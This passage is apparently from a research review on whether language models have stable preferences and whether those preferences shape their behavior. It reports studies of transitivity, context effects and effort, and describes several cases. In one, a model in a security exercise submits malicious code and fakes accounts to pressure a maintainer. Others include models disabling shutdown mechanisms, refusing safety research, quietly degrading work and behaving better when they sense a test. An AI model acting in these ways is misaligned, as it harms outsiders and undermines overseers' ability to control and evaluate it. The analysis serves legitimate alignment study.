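Larger models picked the same statement more consistently when a question was repeated or its options were reordered. The chance that three randomly sampled options formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In these models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. The utilities of larger models also resembled each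 other more, perhaps because their training data overlap.

The researchers tested whether superficial changes to the prompts affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and put long programming logs before the question. The utilities stayed highly correlated across all these versions.

Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to estimate exchange rates between goods. They fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of a good, such as lives saved in a country. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Small differences in utility can change these rates a lot. If two countries have the same a of 0.5 and their values of b differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10 to 1. If b differed by 0.8 instead, the rate would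 be about 5 to 1, even though the ranking of the statements might hardly change.

A utility function fitted to a model's choices among 500 sentences summarizes those choices. Calling it a value system suggests that it also holds for new sentences and that it helps produce the model's behavior outside the questionnaire, which needs a different kind of evidence.

### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the first of these suggestions. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the original study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. In the ladder shown in the research group's summary (MINT Lab, *Incoherent Values?*), the bottom step is a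 faint flicker of contentment, the middle step is a person being happy for ten minutes, and the top step is the most intense happiness of that person's life.

Each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair and in both orders. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement as the ladder rose. A curve passes the test if it never falls. When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so they could tell which steps were better. But only 59.5% of their curves passed. In one failure, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared a human's happiness with saving an alligator from death. It chose the happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

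Six models took the test both with and without reasoning before they answered.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning improved scores in five of six cases, and by a lot in the GPT-5.4 family. Larger models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate large ones may make them more coherent, though they didn't test this.

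A flat curve also passes. If a model rejects every step of a ladder in favor of a much better fixed statement, its choices aren't wrong, but they don't show that it notices the improvements. Opus 4.6, which scored highest of any model with reasoning on, produced unusually flat curves with and without reasoning. In all three GPT-5.4 models, turning reasoning on reduced the share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend, from 77.2% to 66.3% for the full-sized version. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from curves that became flat.

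### How a good fit can hide a cycle

The models' choices were easy to predict, even though they often failed the ladder test. On average, a curve that never falls accounted for 93% of the variation in the models' choices along a ladder. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a formula using the step and the fixed statement, and tested it on held-out pairs. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't, the formula assigned a higher probability of that choice to the first trial 91.8% of the time. After they shuffled the steps, this fell to 66.4%.

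Suppose a model compares each of the seven steps of a ladder with some statement B, and chooses the steps over B at rates of 0, 10, 30, 55, 45, 80 and 100%, in order. The closest curve that never falls replaces both 55 and 45 with 50, and it accounts for 99.4% of the variation. Yet the model's choices contain a cycle, because it prefers the fifth step to the fourth in a direct comparison, the fourth step to B, and B to the fifth step.

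A curve can fail the test without containing a cycle. If it falls from 95% to 85%, for example, the model still usually prefers both steps to B. So as long as a model ranks the steps themselves correctly, at most 40% of curves, the share that fall somewhere, contain cycles of this kind. A curve with seven steps also has six chances to fail. If each move from one step to the next had an independent 8% chance of going down, only 61% of curves would pass.

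The low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found is compatible with this, because three statements drawn at random from 500 are rarely close in value. For example, a chooser could sort the 500 statements into 50 groups of ten and rank the groups perfectly, but toss a coin between members of the same group. Only three statements from the same group could form a cycle, and they would do so a quarter of the time, so about one random triple in 14,000 would form a cycle. A utility function that ranks the groups would predict about 99% of this chooser's answers to random pairs, although the chooser has no stable preferences within any group. A high overall fit is therefore weak evidence about choices between similar options, such as two edits to the same program.

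### Is it noise?

Sampling error could produce some of the falling curves. If a model's true rates for two steps are 50% and 55%, and it answers 20 independent questions about each, the observed rate will fall from the first to the second about a third of the time. But Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, and most observed rates were close to 0 or 1. Sampling error is less likely to explain a large fall between such rates.

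Ajayi and colleagues also argue against noise as the explanation because it should affect all subjects equally. When models answered without reasoning, their average scores ranged from 38% on personal freedom to 68% on life and species. This variation is weak evidence against noise, because Thurstonian noise causes more reversals when the options are close in value, and those two subjects had only three and four ladders.

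In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the idea of a single noisy ranking more directly. If every option has the same amount of noise, choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if a model chooses Z over Y at least half the time and Y over X at least half the time, it must choose Z over X at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates.

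The researchers asked seven open-weight models about every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which pedestrian to sacrifice to a runaway car, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers then simulated choosers with a single noisy ranking and measured how far chance alone made them fall short of the condition. When wording and order were held fixed, every model fell further short than the simulated choosers on every dataset. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

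The typical excess over chance ranged from about 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on pedestrians. An excess of 0.02 points would rarely affect anyone who used the model.

The test also assumes that the noise is equal for all options, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' model lets it differ. Suppose X, Y and Z have averages of 0, 1 and 1.2, with variances of 0.5 for X and Y and 8.5 for Z. Z then wins against Y 53% of the time, and Y wins against X 84% of the time, but Z wins against X only 66% of the time. These choices violate the condition even though they come from a single ranking of the averages. So the result rules out a single ranking with equal noise, but does not necessarily rule out the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. A majority cycle, like the one among the three pedestrians, fits neither version, because in both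 the option with the higher average wins more than half the time.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings and draws one of them for each answer. This resembles a common view that language models can take on many personas. Three consistent rankings are enough to produce a circle among the rooms. Suppose the rankings are X-Z-Y, Y-X-Z and Z-Y-X, from most to least preferred. If the model is equally likely to draw each one, it picks Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z two-thirds of the time each. Votes on a company board can form a circle for the same reason.

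Such mixtures cannot explain every pattern of choices. No ranking can put Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z, so each ranking can contain at most two of these three orderings. The probabilities of choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z can therefore add up to at most 2 under any mixture. If a model makes each of these choices 90% of the time, the probabilities add up to 2.7, and no mixture of rankings can explain them.

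Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, and in most cases these predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The largest gains were on the pedestrians and the half-lives. The rankings do not always look like personas with different values. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third by population, while its main ranking placed it forty-first. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about a fact. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, even though that model's violations were among the largest in the study. If that fit is right, those violations can't come from a mixture of several rankings.

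In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) give more evidence against the mixture. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using violations of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care. They presented six sets of scenarios of differing severity, each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They avoided sampling error by reading the probability the model gave to each option as its first token.

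In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted one rank order. If each choice between two of the seven options were made by coin toss, this would happen in about one set in 400, so the models were not choosing at random. But only 8 sets followed one order with at least 90% probability on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues had to turn reasoning off to read these probabilities, so models that deliberate might choose more consistently.

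The limit on mixtures assumes that the chance of drawing each ranking is the same on every question. This may not hold, because a scenario about a church may make a religious persona more likely than a scenario about a bribe does. Personas could then still explain the choices, but the explanation would depend on context, and it could fit any set of choices unless someone specified in advance which questions call up which persona.

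On their summary page, Ajayi and colleagues say the result for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the later training that makes a chatbot, strongly supports personas. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, but the closest curves that never fall accounted for 96% of the variation in its choices. The researchers also scored the model from its token probabilities, where even a tiny dip can make a curve fail. A mixture of personas might produce the low score, but so might a single ranking with small errors.

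### What averaging can create

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities across its 12 sets. For four of the five models, the averaged probabilities fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and these models nearly agreed on the order, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash's probabilities fitted a mixture after averaging, although none of its 12 separate sets did, so the clear ranking came from the averaging.

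For example, suppose a model shown the three rooms in one order picks Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z 90% of the time each, and makes the opposite choices just as often when the order is reversed. Averaged over both orders, each pair comes out at 50%, which looks like indifference.

Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders of the options before fitting utilities. A model that always answers "A" therefore appears indifferent, and it may well be. But averaging would also hide the order effects that Wasson and colleagues found. In 26 of their 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or the pattern of violations. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm first in one order and second from last in the other.

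### The same question in another setting

Some changes in a model's answers may be sensible. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated Mazeika and colleagues' design with 50 outcomes and five models, but varied the task. The models made their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings by more than chance would explain. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in that region when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script,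 and for none in the other settings. The overall ranking depends on easy comparisons, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease against a nuclear war, so it can stay stable while the order of closely ranked outcomes changes.

Random variation doesn't account for much of this. In a companion test on rankings of countries, changing the task altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons between settings, while rewording the question altered them in 10% and changing the randomness of sampling in 5%. The model had no reason to answer differently in Mazeika and colleagues' programming logs, but it might have one when asked for a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues also observe that a question with no task attached is a setting too, and its results often differed from those in the other settings.

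These results leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what users expected. A model writing a Reddit post may pick what a typical poster would say, just as a novelist can write a cruel character without being cruel. In that case, it makes sense for the answers to vary with the task, but they reflect the model's idea of the posters rather than its own preferences.

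Changing a model's role can have an even larger effect. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested models on the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Mistral Small 3.1 offered the other player about 1% when advising "Player A" and about 44% when told to act as Player A. Presenting the decision as a currency exchange also moved models toward keeping more.

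Cook and colleagues fitted a utility function in which a player who offers a share p, up to half, gets (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p), where α measures dislike of keeping the larger part. Offering half is worth 0.5 whatever the value of α. Offering nothing is worth 0.6 when α is 0.4, so the player keeps everything, but only 0.4 when α is 0.6, so the player splits the money equally. A small change in α can turn a selfish offer into an equal one. The amount of money at stake made little difference, which the economists take as a sign of consistent preferences. But if α changes with the role, observers need to know the role before they can predict the offer. The change here may be reasonable, since an adviser to Player A has a duty to Player A, while a player may care about both people.

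Such a reason is harder to find in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), by Ford, Bahk and colleagues. They gave six models a description of someone's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that a traveler would pay at most $400 for flight A, which costs $350, and at most $300 for flight B, which costs $200. The traveler would gain $50 from A and $100 from B, so the two would be equally attractive if B cost $50 more. If the model answers $120 when asked directly for that price increase, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

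Ford and colleagues found large gaps of this kind, especially between the two types of question, and averaging over repeated calls did not remove them. Their test assumes that a dollar matters equally to the person at any price. That may not be true for someone who can barely afford an apartment, which could explain part of the gap. Because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, the results don't show what the models themselves prefer, but they do show that a program shouldn't rely on one utility function built from such answers.

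Noise, several rankings and sensitivity to context probably all contribute. Noise is most plausible as an explanation for small dips between close options, and least plausible for firm reversals that persist when the choice is repeated. If a model has several rankings, that may explain some of the patterns on pedestrians, but this explanation fails in most of Wasson and colleagues' sets. Context clearly changes answers, but a change can be called sensible only if there is a reason for it, such as a different task or role, stated before anyone sees the results. Swapping the order of the options doesn't provide such a reason.

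An experimenter could try to separate these explanations with the three sentences about rooms. They would first ask about each pair many times in separate sessions, stating the purpose of the choice and keeping the order fixed. If the answers still form a circle, they would ask about all three pairs within each session. A model that draws one ranking per session should then answer consistently within each session, although the ranking would differ between sessions. But a model that can see its earlier answers may make the later ones agree with them, as GPT-OSS-120B may have done when its probabilities became nearly coherent in a single prompt. Consistent sessions would therefore support several rankings only if the same rankings recurred when the experimenter changed which pair came first.

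## Whether behavior follows when the outcome is changed

Utilities fitted to a model's answers may describe something the model works toward, or only how it answers questions. To find out which, an experimenter can keep a task the same and change its outcome. If the model works toward outcomes, its behavior should change with them. To test whether the model has preferences about the process, the experimenter can instead keep the outcome the same and change the steps needed to reach it.

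### Changing the result and changing the act

Suppose the agent in X has been paying a coin to walk through the door to Y. The experimenter can change the result alone by rebuilding the passage so that the same walk, at the same price, leads to a broom cupboard. Replacing the door with a lift that also goes to Y for one coin changes only the act. The agent learns about each change before it pays.

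| | Refuses the lift to Y | Takes the lift to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the door to the cupboard | Cares about both the room and the walk | Cares about the room |
| Takes the door to the cupboard | Cares about the walk | Cares about neither |

An agent that cares about neither change might be following the rule "pay for any exit", but an agent that hadn't understood the changes would behave the same way. The experiment therefore needs a control, some other change that reliably affects behavior, to show that the agent understands what it is told.

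A preference can also be too weak to change a choice. Suppose the agent values Y at 3 coins more than X and would pay 1 coin to avoid a lift. If the fee for Y is 1 coin, it chooses Y whether it has to walk or take the lift, so it seems not to care how it travels. If the fee is 2.5 coins, it still walks but refuses the lift.

With language models, changing the outcome often changes the act as well. For example, if a prompt requests an essay to raise money for a weapons program instead of a hospital, the essay would have a different outcome, but writing it would also mean helping a weapons program, which the model may have a rule against.

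### Working for a preferred cause

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) kept the task fixed and changed the outcome. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to the choices of seven language models. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

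The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. In each prompt, the researchers described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the judges picked the model's entry as the best. They ran each task with pairs of prompts that were identical except for the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

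Three other language models compared the two entries in both orders, without seeing what the sponsor had promised. They judged 8,400 pairs and called more than half of them ties. Among the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The researchers used the same procedure to check whether anything could change the quality of the writing.

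| Entry | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Children's hospital, with an instruction to make every effort | Children's hospital, no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Preferred outcome | Children's hospital, no effort instruction | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
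| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Text length showed the same contrast. The effort instruction lengthened essays by about 17 words and failure reports by about 66. Promising a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one added 0.3 words to essays and 1.6 to failure reports, no more than chance would produce.

A larger gap in utility didn't reliably help the preferred side either. When the researchers sorted the pairs into ten groups by the size of the gap, its share of wins rose and fell without a trend. The share reached 57.3% in the group with the largest gaps, but that excess came from the political policies and seems to reflect worse work for policies the models ranked low, rather than better work for those they ranked high.

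### Was there room to try harder?

Adding an effort instruction to the hospital prompts produced clearly better entries, while replacing the hospital with a preferred outcome did not. This counts against the explanation that the models were already doing their best and no promise could have improved their work.

The effort instruction led to longer texts with rarer words, and the judges tended to favor both, so it may have worked by changing the models' estimate of what the judges wanted. But a model with the goal of winning would have had a reason to write that way without the instruction, if it knew what judges like.

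Another possible explanation is that most of the low-ranked outcomes were also good. In the religion lists, the models ranked saving a thousand people highest and saving one person lowest. An agent with no reason to conserve effort would do its best for either. However, that agent would also have done its best for the children's hospital, so the effort instruction would not have improved its work.

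The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman could reply that harmful causes, presented in the same competition frame, lowered the quality of the work even after the researchers removed outright refusals. This shows that the sentence about the sponsor could affect what the models wrote, but not that they believed it. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, so a model could write a worse essay for such a project whether or not it expected anyone to receive the money.

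A model might also care about the outcomes and still put the same effort into every job. A conscientious translator doesn't work harder for clients whose causes she likes, and training for helpfulness could teach a model a similar norm. Such a norm is a process preference, and it would produce a win rate of about 50% regardless of what the model hoped the sponsor would fund.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that the outcomes it prefers motivate it elsewhere. Their results support this well for these models and tasks, though the interval does not rule out a small effect. They also suggest that strange preferences found in questionnaires aren't necessarily a safety concern. That claim is harder to accept in general, because a model can act on a preference by choosing differently as well as by working harder, and they did not test the strongest models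 available.

### Advice follows preferences more closely than performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared what models choose with how they work. For each of five frontier models, they ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to by the model's preferences, then tested in separate sessions whether the rankings predicted the model's other behavior.

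| Behavior | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to support | Closely matched in all five models (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Closely matched in all five (0.80 to 0.91) |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win a donation | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
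| Multi-step assistant tasks and security puzzles | No significant difference in any model |

The difference in reading accuracy was tiny. One of the two models that did better for preferred entities answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred. Slama and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size in the multi-step tasks, because they tested only ten entities and ran each combination five times.

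Recommending a charity is very similar to stating a preference for one, so the first two rows add little to the original ranking. They do show that users can receive advice shaped by preferences they weren't told about. The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. But a refusal could come from a learned association between certain names and caution, without any aim of directing money elsewhere. Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and think such associations probably explain their results.

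Together, the two studies suggest that a fitted ranking predicts behavior best when the behavior resembles the questions used to fit the ranking. The outcome "a person donates to this charity" was at stake in both the advice and the reading test, but only the advice reliably followed that outcome.

### Costs inferred from diagnoses

A better ranking may come from the decisions one wants to predict. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. In separate sessions, they asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They then worked out how undesirable each outcome would have to be to best explain the decisions.

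Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing illness, 4p for declaring the patient healthy and 0.5 for deferring. The best policy is to diagnose illness when p is above 50%, declare the patient healthy when p is below 12.5%, and defer in between. If the penalty for a missed illness is 10 instead, the lower threshold falls to 5%. An observer can therefore infer the relative sizes of the penalties from the thresholds, provided the system bases its decisions on the probabilities it states.

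Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what costs they used. They compared how often the reported costs and the inferred costs each implied the decision the model had made.

| Model | Decisions that fit the reported costs | Decisions that fit the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
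| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs had an advantage, since the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. Even so, a model that reported its costs accurately shouldn't have scored as low as 24%.

The inferred costs were also less stable than a preference should be. When the prompt supplied the true probability of illness, the models deferred less often and the costs that best explained their decisions changed. Better information about a patient should not change how bad it is to miss an illness. Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much this information would improve decisions if the original costs stayed fixed, and their predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements.

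They also told the models which costs to use. This usually moved the inferred costs toward the stated ones, but sometimes they overshot or moved the wrong way. GPT-5's inferred costs moved the wrong way 12.5% of the time at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning. A model's behavior can therefore follow stated costs when the instructions ask for it, but this is better evidence of how well the model follows instructions than of what it cares about.

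### Ratings, choices and actual tasks

The way an experimenter asks can matter even when the situation doesn't change. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) presented 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations. Each configuration rated responses supplied by the researchers one at a time, chose between pairs of them and wrote its own answer. It later chose between that answer and the supplied responses.

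Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In 10 of them, the ratings reliably predicted the choices across all four collections of situations. The typical configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response offering support and financial advice but chose a different response in all eight paired comparisons. Its own answer was mostly about legal options and safety.

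All 17 configurations that met the requirements for the last comparison preferred their own earlier answers. A model may prefer its answer because of the content, because it wrote it, or simply because the style is familiar. Chetvergov and colleagues' design doesn't separate these explanations, since the answers differ in content as well as in origin. An experimenter could keep the text fixed and tell the model in some trials that someone else had written it.

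Games give another example of the gap between questionnaires and choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares weights estimated from one-off questions and from strategic games. Models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the one-off questions than in the games.

 

In many of these questions, the models' choices had no consequences for them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 10 words or 20. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, like sorting or converting temperatures, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in models with greater general capability.

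This choice could reflect a preference about acts, because the kind of work differed while output length was similar. But a long sorting job also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so a model aiming for correct results might also choose the short version. An experimenter could separate these explanations by offering a tool that sorts the words without error. A model avoiding the work would still prefer the short list if it had to sort by hand, but a model avoiding mistakes would have no reason to reject a long list once the tool guaranteed the result.

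### Acts, consequences and stated reasons

Moral dilemmas offer a more direct way to separate acts from consequences. An early example, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), varied whether a harm was a necessary means to a good result or a side effect of it, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. GPT-4 and Claude 2, like the human participants, judged an action less permissible when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. Their judgments therefore depended both on how the result came about and on what difference the action made. However, the models were only judging someone else's conduct and did not have to act themselves.

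Changing the number of victims tests concern for consequences more simply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) told models that they controlled a trolley heading toward five people, and that diverting it would kill one person in one case and two in another. They described the models' answers as revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley was hypothetical and that the models probably didn't think they were facing a real choice. The answers can still show how a model's verdicts depend on the number of deaths, but they are weak evidence about what the model would do with a real trolley.

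Researchers can also read the reasons a model gives. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway et al., 2025) classified models' reasoning in trolley problems. Consequentialist reasons appeal to results, such as the number of lives saved, and deontological reasons appeal to duties, such as a duty not to kill. Models leaned toward duties in the reasoning they wrote before answering and toward results in the explanations they wrote afterwards.

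The model made the same choice in both cases, but its explanation depended on when it gave it. That shift is one reason to treat a stated rationale as weak evidence of what drove a choice. Models learn from human writing how people justify decisions, so they can produce a good justification for a choice that had some other cause. Slama and colleagues found a possible case of this in the reading test. One model sometimes said it was refusing because helping would be cheating, but it refused more often for entities it liked less.

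A model's stated reason is more useful when it leads to a prediction. If a model says it diverted the trolley because five lives outweigh one, the experimenter can put one person on each track. If the model still diverts the trolley, the difference in numbers didn't decide its choice. If it no longer diverts the trolley, the result fits its explanation, but it also fits the rule "divert toward the smaller number", which a model could follow without caring whether anyone lives.

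### Replaying a security incident

Models acting as agents can do things that nobody asked about, which makes their behavior more informative and harder to interpret. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The exercise allowed internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm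 resulted.

The record fits several explanations. The model may have pursued the data without giving any weight to the people affected. It may have given them weight but believed they were part of the simulation. Or it may have repeated a pattern from training exercises in which it was allowed to attack every target.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and changed parts of it. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. If the attacks depended on that belief, correcting it should have reduced them. UK AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

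These results count against the idea that a simple mistake about who was real caused the attacks. They don't rule it out, because the model may not have believed what the experimenters told it, and its answer to a direct question may not reflect what it assumes during a task. They also don't show whether the model was working toward the data. A replay could test this by placing the data where the attack would no longer help the model reach it. A model working toward the data would then have no reason to attack, while one repeating a learned pattern might attack anyway.

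### Work that gets worse without a refusal

A model that objects to a task may do it badly instead of declining it. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did worse work for harmful causes even when they didn't refuse, but preferred outcomes brought no matching improvement. Objections to a task may reduce the quality of a model's work more readily than attractive outcomes improve it.

A model may object to a task because of its result or because of the act itself. Suppose a researcher asks a model to find ways for AI systems to evade monitors, the programs that watch them for bad behavior. The model might object because it expects the work to make the world more dangerous, or because it has a rule against helping anyone evade a monitor, whatever the result. An experimenter could ask the model to write the same program under two descriptions, one saying it will be used to attack a monitor and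 the other saying it will be used to repair one. A model with the rule might also react to the word "evade", so the descriptions would have to share as much wording as possible. Even then, the model could score lower under one description because it is less able or less willing to do the task, and formal measures of goal-directedness try to separate these two causes.

A model can also object openly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research. A user who gets a refusal knows the work hasn't been done, but the model's reason is as uncertain as when it does poor work without refusing.

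### Resisting shutdown

In 2025, researchers disagreed about what changing a model's instructions showed. Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade reported that some models disabled the shutdown mechanism so they could continue, even when instructed not to interfere.

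A model with the goal of surviving might resist shutdown, but so might one with the goal of finishing its tasks. Or the model may have interpreted the instruction to complete the tasks as taking priority over the instruction to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this last explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that resistance fell, but some models still resisted.

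The clarification is good evidence that confusion about priorities caused much of the resistance. It doesn't show that the models were indifferent to shutdown, because a model that prefers to keep running may still obey a clear order. The remaining resistance doesn't show self-preservation either. Changing the outcome of the shutdown would help test for it. If the model has already finished its tasks, only a wish to keep running gives it a reason to resist. If another copy will finish the tasks after the shutdown, a model that cares only about the tasks can let the shutdown happen.

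### When a model recognizes a test

All these experiments assume that the model treats the situation as real. A model that recognizes a test may expect none of the promised results to occur, so changing them may not affect its behavior.

Suppose a model takes a promised outcome seriously one time in five. When it does, its work for a preferred outcome wins 60% of comparisons, and otherwise 50%. Its overall win rate is then 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52%, well inside the interval Zhou and Ackerman found. If taking the promise seriously raised the win rate to 80%, the overall rate would be 56%, outside the interval. So if the model takes such promises seriously only occasionally, their result rules out a strong effect on its work but not a moderate one.

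Recognizing a test can also make a model look safer. In the replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often remarked that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Suppose an older model attacks in 40% of runs, and a newer one attacks in 10% of runs when it suspects a test and 40% when it doesn't. If the newer model suspects a test in 90% of runs, it attacks in 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% of runs overall. That improvement would disappear wherever the model stopped suspecting a test.

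Adding and removing clues that a situation is a test, while keeping the task the same, gives better evidence than looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test. Looking only at those runs is unreliable because a model may suspect a test without writing it down, or mention one without acting on the idea. Those runs may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as ending sooner. If behavior changes with the clues, results from the test may not carry over to ordinary use. If it doesn't, the model may be ignoring the clues, or may have recognized the test in every version.

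When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its bad behavior is harder to dismiss than its good behavior. In the July incident, the model was in a test, but some of the people it targeted were real. A system that attacks whenever it concludes that its targets are simulated is dangerous if it reaches that conclusion for poor reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat undesired behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

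Experimenters can reduce the problem of disbelief by using results the model can observe. The agent on the ring could walk through the rebuilt passage once, see the cupboard, and return to X before choosing. A language model can't check whether a sponsor has saved a thousand lives, but it can check whether finishing one job quickly gives it more time for the next, or whether a file it was asked to protect is still there. After the model has seen its actions lead to such results several times, the experimenter can change the results and watch what it does.

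## Measures of goal-directedness from actions and from internal activity

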